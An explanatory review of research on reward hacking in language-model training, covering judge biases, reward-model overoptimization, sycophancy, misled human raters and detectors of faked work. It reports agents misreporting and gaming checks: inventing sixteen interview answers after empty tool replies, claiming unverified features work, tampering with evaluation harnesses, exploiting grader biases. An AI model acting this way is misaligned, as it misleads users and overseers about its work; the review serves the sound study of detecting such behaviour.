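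In reinforcement learning with three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. Some margins were tiny, such as 42.4% against 42.2% on one length-corrected comparison. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. That seems right, because a better final score doesn't show how the policy earned its reward during training. The method needs many model calls for each rubric. A defect will also stay in the rubric if the underlying model can't detect it, because the same model writes the attacks, confirms the defects and makes the repairs.

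### Overselling in real coding sessions

Outside training, the user often has only the agent's own summary to judge the work by, and a summary is easy to fake. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), the AI research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions from its own staff's work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Transluce counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's evidence supports. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions.

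In one case, the agent had to interview the user about a software plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up a decision for each and committed them to the project in a decisions file. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A grader given only the file would have seen what looked like a complete record of an interview. No grader could have recomputed the answers without interviewing the user again, but one with access to the log of tool calls could have found the sixteen empty replies.

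A milder case was harder to judge. An agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had added the link to the layout and confirmed that the new version was online, so it could reasonably infer that the link worked, but it had not verified this.

The 1.8% covers only severe cases. Transluce tuned its judge, Claude Opus 5, to avoid false alarms and had a second model argue against every severe verdict. It also found omissions hard to detect, because finding one requires checking the whole session for something that isn't there. So the true rate may well be higher. But these sessions were ordinary use, and they don't show that training rewarded the behaviour. At most, they imply that a training grader that relied on such summaries would reward it.

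Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes similar problems from one heavy user's experience. The author often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and expects this to make the problems more common and more visible.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is a more demanding standard for code than passing tests. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on issues in real repositories, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' own tests. METR also checked each change for other reasons to reject it, such as missing tests, wrong documentation or brittle code, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimated what the model could do.

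*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues at the company Cognition, 2026) describes a benchmark built around this standard. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A submission with any such fault scores zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution online, which keeps one mechanical exploit out of the scores.

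Some of FrontierCode's checks test whether an agent's work serves its purpose, not just whether it looks right. For example, maintainers usually want a fix to come with new tests, and an agent can meet that requirement with a test that always passes. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. This rules out tests that always pass, but not all useless ones. A test that only checks whether a newly added function exists would fail on the old code and pass on the new, whatever the function does.

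Before a task enters the benchmark, its author also plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. This is much like RubricArmor's attack step, except that an expert in the project does it. It also takes a lot of time, as the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model in Cognition's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks. A low score doesn't directly measure superficial compliance, because a maintainer may reject an honest attempt that doesn't work or a sound one that ignores the project's conventions.

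### When the instruction is at fault

One FrontierCode task asked the agent to write a helper function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the helper for the first line and sent the rest straight to the standard error stream. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, the first line and the rest will go to different places. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

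It's debatable who is at fault. The later lines are part of the warning message, so the instruction covers them. But the instruction describes warnings by their "warning:" prefix, which only the first line has, so an agent could reasonably take it to mean only lines with that prefix.

Lu and colleagues deliberately keep their instructions short, about a third as long as those in the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, because human contributors also have to infer much of what a maintainer wants. But they consider the benchmark at fault if a test requires behaviour that neither the instruction nor the codebase mentions. This suggests that when a policy follows only the literal instruction, the policy is at fault if a competent person with the same material would have known better, and the task-writer is at fault otherwise.

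By this standard, the empty model file and putting Paris in Asia are clearly the policy's failures, since nobody needs an instruction to avoid them. But a policy that answers a medical question without seeing the rubric can't know it has to write "ligament laxity" word for word, and an answer that says the same thing in other words may be just as good. For cases in between, the best check is probably to have other people try the task. Cognition's researchers do this for a random sample of tasks, and each task's author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the grader rejects that solution, the rubric is too rigid.

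Developers should rewrite the instruction if nobody could have inferred the requirement, because penalizing the thin answer trains the policy to guess at unstated preferences. If the requirement was obvious, they should fix the grader instead. A longer instruction would not have prevented DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit, because the checker would still have accepted an empty file.

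## Outputs that exploit the evaluator's judgment

An empty model file passes if the checklist doesn't require a working model. Evaluators can also misjudge items that are on the checklist, and both language models and people tend to do so in consistent ways. They may overrate answers that are long, sound confident, or agree with the person asking. Training on their ratings then teaches the policy to write the kinds of answers they overrate.

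### Why selecting high scores selects for bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that an LLM judge gives a response $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

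Noise in the evaluator's scores mostly cancels out over many training updates, because nothing in an answer's text makes the same error likely to recur. Bias is tied to features of the text, so the policy can reproduce those features and get an inflated score again.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, half of them good (quality 6) and half mediocre (quality 5). One in five answers of each kind includes self-praise. The judge adds 1 point for self-praise, but the praise replaces useful content and lowers true quality by 0.4 points. Ignoring noise, a good answer scores 6 without self-praise and $6 - 0.4 + 1 = 6.6$ with it. A mediocre answer scores 5 without it and 5.6 with it.

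| Answers kept | Average score | Average true quality | Share with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.62 | 5.42 | 20% |
| Top 50 by score | 6.12 | 5.92 | 20% |
| Top 10 by score | 6.60 | 5.60 | 100% |

Keeping the top half removes the mediocre answers, so quality rises with the score. Among the good answers, though, scores differ only because of self-praise. Keeping the top ten therefore selects only for self-praise, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning doesn't discard answers, but making high-scoring ones more probable has much the same effect.

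### Reward-model overoptimization

Researchers first measured this rise and fall carefully in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

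One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far a method had moved the policy's answers from the original distribution by the KL divergence, and took its square root, $d$. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. They chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

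Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. If an answer's score is some amount above average, its expected quality is above average by a fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of that amount. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better. That is disappointing, but choosing a higher score never makes things worse. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that other kinds of error must be at work. In the self-praise example, quality falls because the feature that the judge overrates also damages the answer.

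*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect, so a developer cannot calculate from their results how much optimization a given dataset can support.

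### Experiments with planted biases

In real training, nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if it detected a particular feature. The features were certain words, a strict output format, phrases of blessing, and explicit self-praise. They trained the policy, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B, on either general instructions or medical questions.

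Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking, in which the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the strict format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features there, so it had little chance to receive the bonus.

To explain why hacking began much earlier in some runs, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For a given feature, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

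| Task | Planted preference | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Strict format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, hacking started later when the odds ratio was lower. A plausible reason is that training for good answers also strengthens features that tend to accompany them and suppresses those that usually accompany bad ones. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence, although the pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

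The planted biases lowered the models' performance. On an instruction-following test, training raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 without a planted bias but lowered it to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. On medical questions, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it. However, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM to compare answers, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the worse instruction-follower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked style suits the comparing model's preferences.

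This kind of hacking is also hard to spot in a single answer, which may read well. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early answers with later ones, without seeing how the reward was built, detected it in all six and estimated fairly accurately when it began.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Real judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict, from measurements taken before training, which of these weaknesses a policy would exploit in LLM judges of maths answers. They used 14 families of degenerate answers that contain no real mathematical work, including bare symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness, fake system messages, and instructions addressed to the grader.

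The prediction uses two measured rates for each family. The first is a judge's false-positive rate, the fraction of 471 problems on which the judge accepted one fixed example of the family (or fresh random text, for gibberish) as the answer. The second is how often the starting policy produced the family when sampled 16 times on each of 250 problems at each difficulty level. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the family's exposure, its expected number of rewards per step.

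Exposure identified the first exploited family in all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold. It also did well at separating families that the policy went on to exploit from those it didn't. In the core experiments, a randomly chosen exploited family had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The same comparison gave 93.7% using only the judge's false-positive rate, so that rate carries much of the information, and 84.7% using only the policy's rate. No family with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

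In a cleaner test, Lyu and colleagues planted only two families in each of six runs, choosing them so that one appeared more often but the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. In two runs, the winning family appeared only about three quarters as often as its rival, but the judge accepted it at three times the rate, giving it more than twice the exposure. In the other four, the winning family had the lower acceptance rate but appeared 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. The family with more exposure won all six runs, and exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin.

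These predictions cover only the first exploit. In three of those last four runs, the rival family later replaced the winner. Suppose the judge accepts the winner 61% of the time and the rival 90% of the time. Once the winner fills most of a group of responses, the group's average reward approaches 0.61, so the rival scores above average and training makes it more likely. The rival can take over in this way only if the policy still occasionally produces it.

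An audit can measure only the patterns somebody has listed, and this is its main practical limit. A policy larger than the small one in these experiments could produce patterns outside the 14 families.

### A judge that operates the web page

Qwen's frontend experiments are a less artificial case. Error-free code can still produce a bad web page, so the Qwen team used LLM judges with detailed checklists. The team's paper, *The Verification Horizon*, compares static judges, which score a page from fixed screenshots and source code, with an interactive judge that has the page tested in a live browser.

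Across 671 tasks, the static judge's ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with the human ranking, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. A training reward has to distinguish between individual pages, so a judge that ranks models well can still provide a poor reward.

When the team trained on scores from static judges, the policy wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. The judges could detect whether code for a feature was present, but not whether the feature worked.

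For the interactive judge, a planner reads the task and the page's structure, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in the browser and records what happens. A judge model then scores frames of the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist. With this reward, code length stayed stable during training, and test scores were higher than with either static judge.

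The team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned an intermediate model on the chosen attempts. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, so people could see at least some of the improvement. But the interactive judge still reads the source code and tests only the actions on its list, so a page that responded properly to predictable clicks and little else might score well.

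The judge is also noisy. When it scored the same recordings five times, a model's Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons, had a standard deviation of 8.5 to 11.4 points. The two models in this test were about 40 points apart. Repeated judging can average out this noise, but it would not have removed the static judges' preference for longer code.

### Misled human raters

Human raters also have limited time and information. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment in training a policy on an approximation of the raters' judgment. The two tasks were to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and to write a program. Evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program.

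RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. People also became worse at recognizing wrong outputs. The share of wrong answers about stories that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The story model fabricated more convincing evidence, and the programs became harder to read. Many wrong programs also passed the few tests that the evaluators wrote. This is less surprising because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests.

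Later work cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the reward models for the story task never saw the story. The policy saw only the beginning, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of the examples. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and added a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

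They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. The missing text was also only part of the explanation. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning prompt but again cut the story short for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about typical RLHF. They better fit the narrower claim that a reward model unable to check an answer against the facts can reward only how convincing the answer sounds.

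On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that positive user evaluations persuaded the company to launch it. The new reward and the user evaluations both relied on users' immediate reactions, so the evaluations were likely to share the reward's bias.

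User feedback isn't always this easy to exploit. The Qwen team, which calls users the most faithful verifiers, trained on feedback from senior engineers who used a coding assistant at work. Excluding the message that opened each task, 20.0% of the engineers' messages contained negative feedback and 3.5% contained positive feedback. Over half of the complaints were about errors in execution. A program that crashes gives an engineer direct evidence against the assistant's work, which a user who enjoys a flattering reply may not have.

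### When agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$ before training and corrects it otherwise. Let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ be the average rewards for the two kinds of answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of optimization. When $\beta$ is small, the probability of agreement changes by approximately

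$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}).$$

Training increases agreement if agreeing answers receive more reward on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes this increase slow for a model that almost never agrees with a certain falsehood, because the factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$.

A reward can reduce sycophancy under weak optimization but increase it under stronger optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects them otherwise. Corrections always earn 6, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 5 and 10% earn 9. Agreeing answers earn less on average (5.4), so weak optimization reduces agreement. Best-of-2 sampling returns an agreeing answer about 30% of the time. But answers that earn 9 make up 5% of all samples, and best-of-64 sampling returns one with probability $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$. A brief test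 could therefore suggest that a reward discourages sycophancy when longer optimization would increase it.

In RLHF, the difference in reward can come from the raters' preference for agreement. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't remove this effect, because the reward model learns their preference more precisely. Gao and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies shifts in the raters' state as another source of bias and proposes an audit to detect it.

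Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level before training. The trainer has to know which answers agree with a false belief, and this is easier to determine on a test set than in open conversation.

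### Stronger judges, ensembles and reference answers

Stronger graders usually help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong grader made far fewer errors than the weak one. Using a larger policy did not help. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

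A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit it in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges: a model that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers, and the original model before that fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs and the original in only one. Larger judges are not necessarily more robust either. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted almost none of the degenerate answers except one kind, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. A specialized judge with half a billion parameters accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems.

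Researchers who use a stronger judge to measure hacking also have to consider that judge's biases. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would only shift the stronger judge's scores up or down, and could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes, so they also examined the disputed criteria and the policy's outputs, and found signs of formulaic shortcuts.

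Ensembles, which combine several judges, remove only the errors that the judges don't share. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad answers, and a reward requires all three to accept. Only 0.1% of bad answers get through if the judges' errors are independent, but 10% still do if they all make the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity also rejects more good answers, about 14% if each judge independently rejects 5%. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 empirical paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

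Judges' errors probably overlap more for some exploits than for others. Lyu and colleagues' judges differed greatly in which degenerate answers they accepted, so combining the judges would stop many of those answers. The subtler errors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, such as giving full credit for half of a requirement, occurred in nearly the same proportions with both training graders. But both graders came from OpenAI, so errors might overlap less between judges from different developers.

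An LLM judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer. All of Lyu and colleagues' judges had one, and most still accepted some text that contained no answer. A rule-based program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference is harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues' program agreed with human labels on 195 of 200 responses and wrongly rejected the other five, which were correct answers in the wrong format. But such a program only works for tasks with a short, recognizable answer, which rules out most of the work developers use LLM judges for.

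Blocking a known exploit can shift the policy to another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs and blocked the family of exploits that had become dominant, the policy began using a different family only 10 and 20 steps later. More general penalties can work better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested several such penalties in two environments, one of which partly rewarded sycophancy in medical conversations. The best performed about as well as training without an exploitable reward, with no significant increase in hacking, but results varied between runs and depended on imperfect detection.

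Judges also make errors because they lack evidence. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' experiment could check arguments once it had the story, and Qwen's judge could check whether buttons worked once it had a recording of them being pressed. Debate and critique aim to provide similar help when people cannot find the evidence themselves. Better evidence takes more resources to collect, however. The Qwen team would have liked an agent that decided each click after seeing the result of the last, but found this too resource-intensive and too prone to compounding errors, so its planner writes the whole list of actions in advance.

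## The cost of checking work against the cost of faking it

Better evidence helps a grader only if developers can afford to collect it for every reinforcement learning rollout. Checking an answer is easier than finding one for some tasks, and people often assume from this that developers can afford it. But that assumption overlooks a policy that fakes the work, which skips the effort of finding an answer.

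### Where checking is easier than solving

Factoring is the clearest example of work that is much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and reveals only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Sudoku solutions and formal proofs of a fixed statement are also easier to check than to find. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that claims are easier to audit when the system has a check like this built in. For example, AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid results.

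*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also gives examples where checking a result takes about as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a grader can check the answer to a hard maths problem by comparing two numbers, and with a good test suite, a reviewer doesn't have to read the code. But somebody has to do that work beforehand, like the maintainers who spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task.

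The same essay claims that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building it took a team of engineers many years. That seems right for what a visitor can see, such as whether photos load, but a visitor can't confirm that the site stores passwords safely.

### The claim that the relation is reversing

In June 2026, *The Verification Horizon* argued that checking a coding agent's solution, once easier than producing it, is becoming the harder task. Stronger models can now produce complicated solutions fairly easily, but it is difficult to tell reliably whether a solution does what the user wanted. The Qwen team wants a grader to be practical to run at training scale, faithful to the user's intent, and robust against exploitation by a policy. Most graders have two of these properties. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover little of the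 intent. LLM judges also scale well and are more faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

The team's work on whole repositories illustrates the difficulty. Each of the 104 tasks required a model to write a complete software project from a specification. An evaluator agent turned the specification into a checklist, inspected the code and scored it. The team then compared the evaluator's scores with the results of the original project's tests. Early evaluators often read the code without running it, so they passed plausible code that didn't work. Some fixed the code before grading it, and others excused failing tests.

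With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four attempts 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Still more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% with the better instructions.

Training for longer on a larger, unchecked set of attempts raised a model's benchmark score more than training on a smaller, checked set. The team fine-tuned the model on about 9,100 attempts that the evaluator had scored highly, and its score rose from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.6, and training for longer on all 19,050 attempts raised it to 24.8. These attempts came from a model that had not trained against the evaluator, so the result concerns ordinary mistakes more than fakes.

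All this shows that checking is unreliable, but not that it takes more effort than generating. OpenAI has evidence that it can take much less. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that can search the whole repository and run code. It caught a large share of the serious bugs in a test set and used a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. The paper's explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few targeted checks.

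The test set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't show how many the reviewer missed. As the reviewer's budget shrank, its performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The two teams' findings are still compatible. A reviewer can reject a change after finding one serious bug, but can safely accept it only with good reason to think there are none.

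### Doing, faking and telling apart

People usually compare the effort of doing work with the effort of checking it. For reward hacking, the effort of producing a plausible fake also matters.

| Task | Doing the work | Producing a fake | Telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a product of two huge primes | Practically impossible | Write down any two numbers | Multiply them |
| Train and evaluate a model | Run the training | Invent three figures and save an empty file | Load the model and run it on new data |
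| Interview a user and record the answers | Ask the user | Invent the answers | Read the log or ask the user again |
| Report a news story | Find sources and question them | Generate an article | Trace each claim, sometimes with an expert's help |

Factoring is a safe training task because a quick check exposes every fake answer, not because factoring is hard. The news story is the opposite, since a fake takes almost no effort to write and exposing it may require much of the reporting a real story would need.

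In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation with the cost of checking it. They had seven language models write 5,880 false or misleading articles on 60 topics, either from scratch or by altering a true article. For the articles that looked most worth checking and hardest to check, checking with an AI agent that could search the web cost 3 to 169 times as much as generation. Some articles attributed claims to real institutions, and the agent could not settle those claims without an expert or non-public data. The ratios don't apply directly to coding tasks, because the models were writing news articles and were not trained against the fact-checker. They do show that producing a fake can cost much less than exposing it.

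How often the work has to be repeated also matters. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that a scientific author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. Similarly, in training, developers can reuse a test suite for every rollout on a task, but a judge that reads the code has to start again for each one.

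### When faking pays

Suppose that on a given task an honest attempt earns the reward with probability $h$, and a fake earns it with probability $f$. If a share $s$ of the attempts are fakes, the average reward is $sf + (1-s)h$. The average advantage of a fake is therefore

$$f - [sf + (1-s)h] = (1-s)(f-h).$$

Training makes faking more likely whenever $f$ is greater than $h$. The effort needed to do or fake the work doesn't appear in this formula, because the basic reward is the same for a short attempt as for a long one.

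The comparison also depends on the task. If a grader accepts 30% of fakes, faking earns less reward on average than honest work on a task that the policy solves 80% of the time, but much more on one that it solves 10% of the time. A policy that can tell these tasks apart could learn to work honestly on easy tasks and fake hard ones, and its results on the easy ones would show no sign of the faking.

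*The Verification Horizon* gives real pass rates for the same comparison. Rollouts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts and 41.5% for those that tampered with the evaluation harness. Both exploits are mechanical, and the tasks may have differed in difficulty, but on these figures training would favour retrieval and discourage tampering.

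The compute an attempt takes matters once the trainer penalizes length or compute use. Suppose an honest attempt takes 10 units of compute and succeeds 20% of the time, while a fake takes 1 unit and passes the grader with probability $f$. With a fixed compute budget, the policy can make ten fake attempts in place of one honest attempt, so the relevant comparison is reward per unit. Honest work earns $0.2/10 = 0.02$ per unit and the fake earns $f/1$, so faking earns more unless the grader catches at least 98% of fakes.

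If the trainer subtracts a smaller penalty, 0.01 per unit, from the reward, honest work earns $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ on average and a fake earns $f - 0.01$.

| How the trainer charges | Share of fakes the grader must catch for faking not to pay |
|---|---|
| No charge | 80% |
| 0.01 per unit, subtracted from the reward | 89% |
| Reward per unit of a fixed budget | 98% |

Trainers have good reasons to discourage needlessly long attempts, but the same charge makes a short fake more attractive.

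### How much of the rewarded work is bad

Even a small rate of false acceptance can do a lot of damage when good work is rare. Let $g$ be the share of attempts that are good, and suppose the grader accepts all good work and a fraction $\alpha$ of bad work. The share of rewarded work that is bad is

$$\frac{(1-g)\alpha}{g + (1-g)\alpha}.$$

| Share of attempts that are good | Bad share of rewarded work if $\alpha$ = 5% | $\alpha$ needed to keep the bad share at 5% |
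|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.05% |

When half of all attempts are good, 5% of the work a grader rewards might be bad. If only one in twenty attempts is good, about half of the work the same grader rewards will be bad. To keep that share at 5%, the grader would have to reward bad attempts one-nineteenth as often without rejecting any more good ones. Bad work here includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate fakes.

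*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a related problem, which it calls a contamination trap, in systems that generate ideas, keep those that a verifier accepts, and retrain on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid ideas become rarer, so a false-positive rate that was once harmless can let in more invalid ideas than new valid ones. Suppose 60% of the output is invalid, 3% is valid and new, and the verifier accepts everything valid. The system then accepts more invalid ideas than new valid ones if the false-positive rate exceeds $3/60 = 5\%$. If new valid ideas become ten times rarer and the invalid share stays the same, this threshold drops to 0.5%.

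This model counts only new discoveries, whereas a coding grader can keep rewarding correct fixes indefinitely. On a fixed set of tasks, an improving policy would produce more good work, and the share of bad work would fall. But trainers drop tasks that every rollout solves and may add harder ones, so good work can stay scarce.

Tasks that the policy can't solve are the worst case. An exact grader rejects every attempt at them, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a grader accepts 5% of bad work and its errors are independent, at least one of 16 rollouts passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$. More than half of the groups of 16 rollouts on these tasks then contribute to training, and all the rewards in them go to bad work.

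### What detectors catch

A second check could look for fakes among the accepted work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models detect such fakes. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding sessions, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them.

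GPT-5.2, the best detector tested in January 2026, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so 63% does not mean it caught 63% of the hacks. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix, so 45% looks very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single sessions, but it missed most of the hacks.

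Comparing attempts suits reinforcement learning, where the trainer already has a group of them for each task. However, models identified the type of hack less accurately when hacks made up more of the group. Comparison may therefore work worst once most attempts use an exploit.

The detectors tended to wrongly call a session benign if the user had accepted the result or if the agent had openly admitted a shortcut. They also wrongly dismissed some poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering.

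In TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with semantic hacks than with syntactic ones, but their categories don't match the ones used here. Their syntactic class includes hardcoded outputs and code that handles only the tested cases, both of which can be semantic exploits as the term is used here. Their semantic class includes information leakage and searching the web for the solution, which are often mechanical. The gap also concerns how well models identified the type of hack, not whether they noticed one. So TRACE doesn't establish that exploits isolation cannot prevent are harder to detect.

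*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. It combined eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best AUROC was 0.962, meaning a randomly chosen hack received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example about 96% of the time. The two best models with complete results were right on more than 93% of examples.

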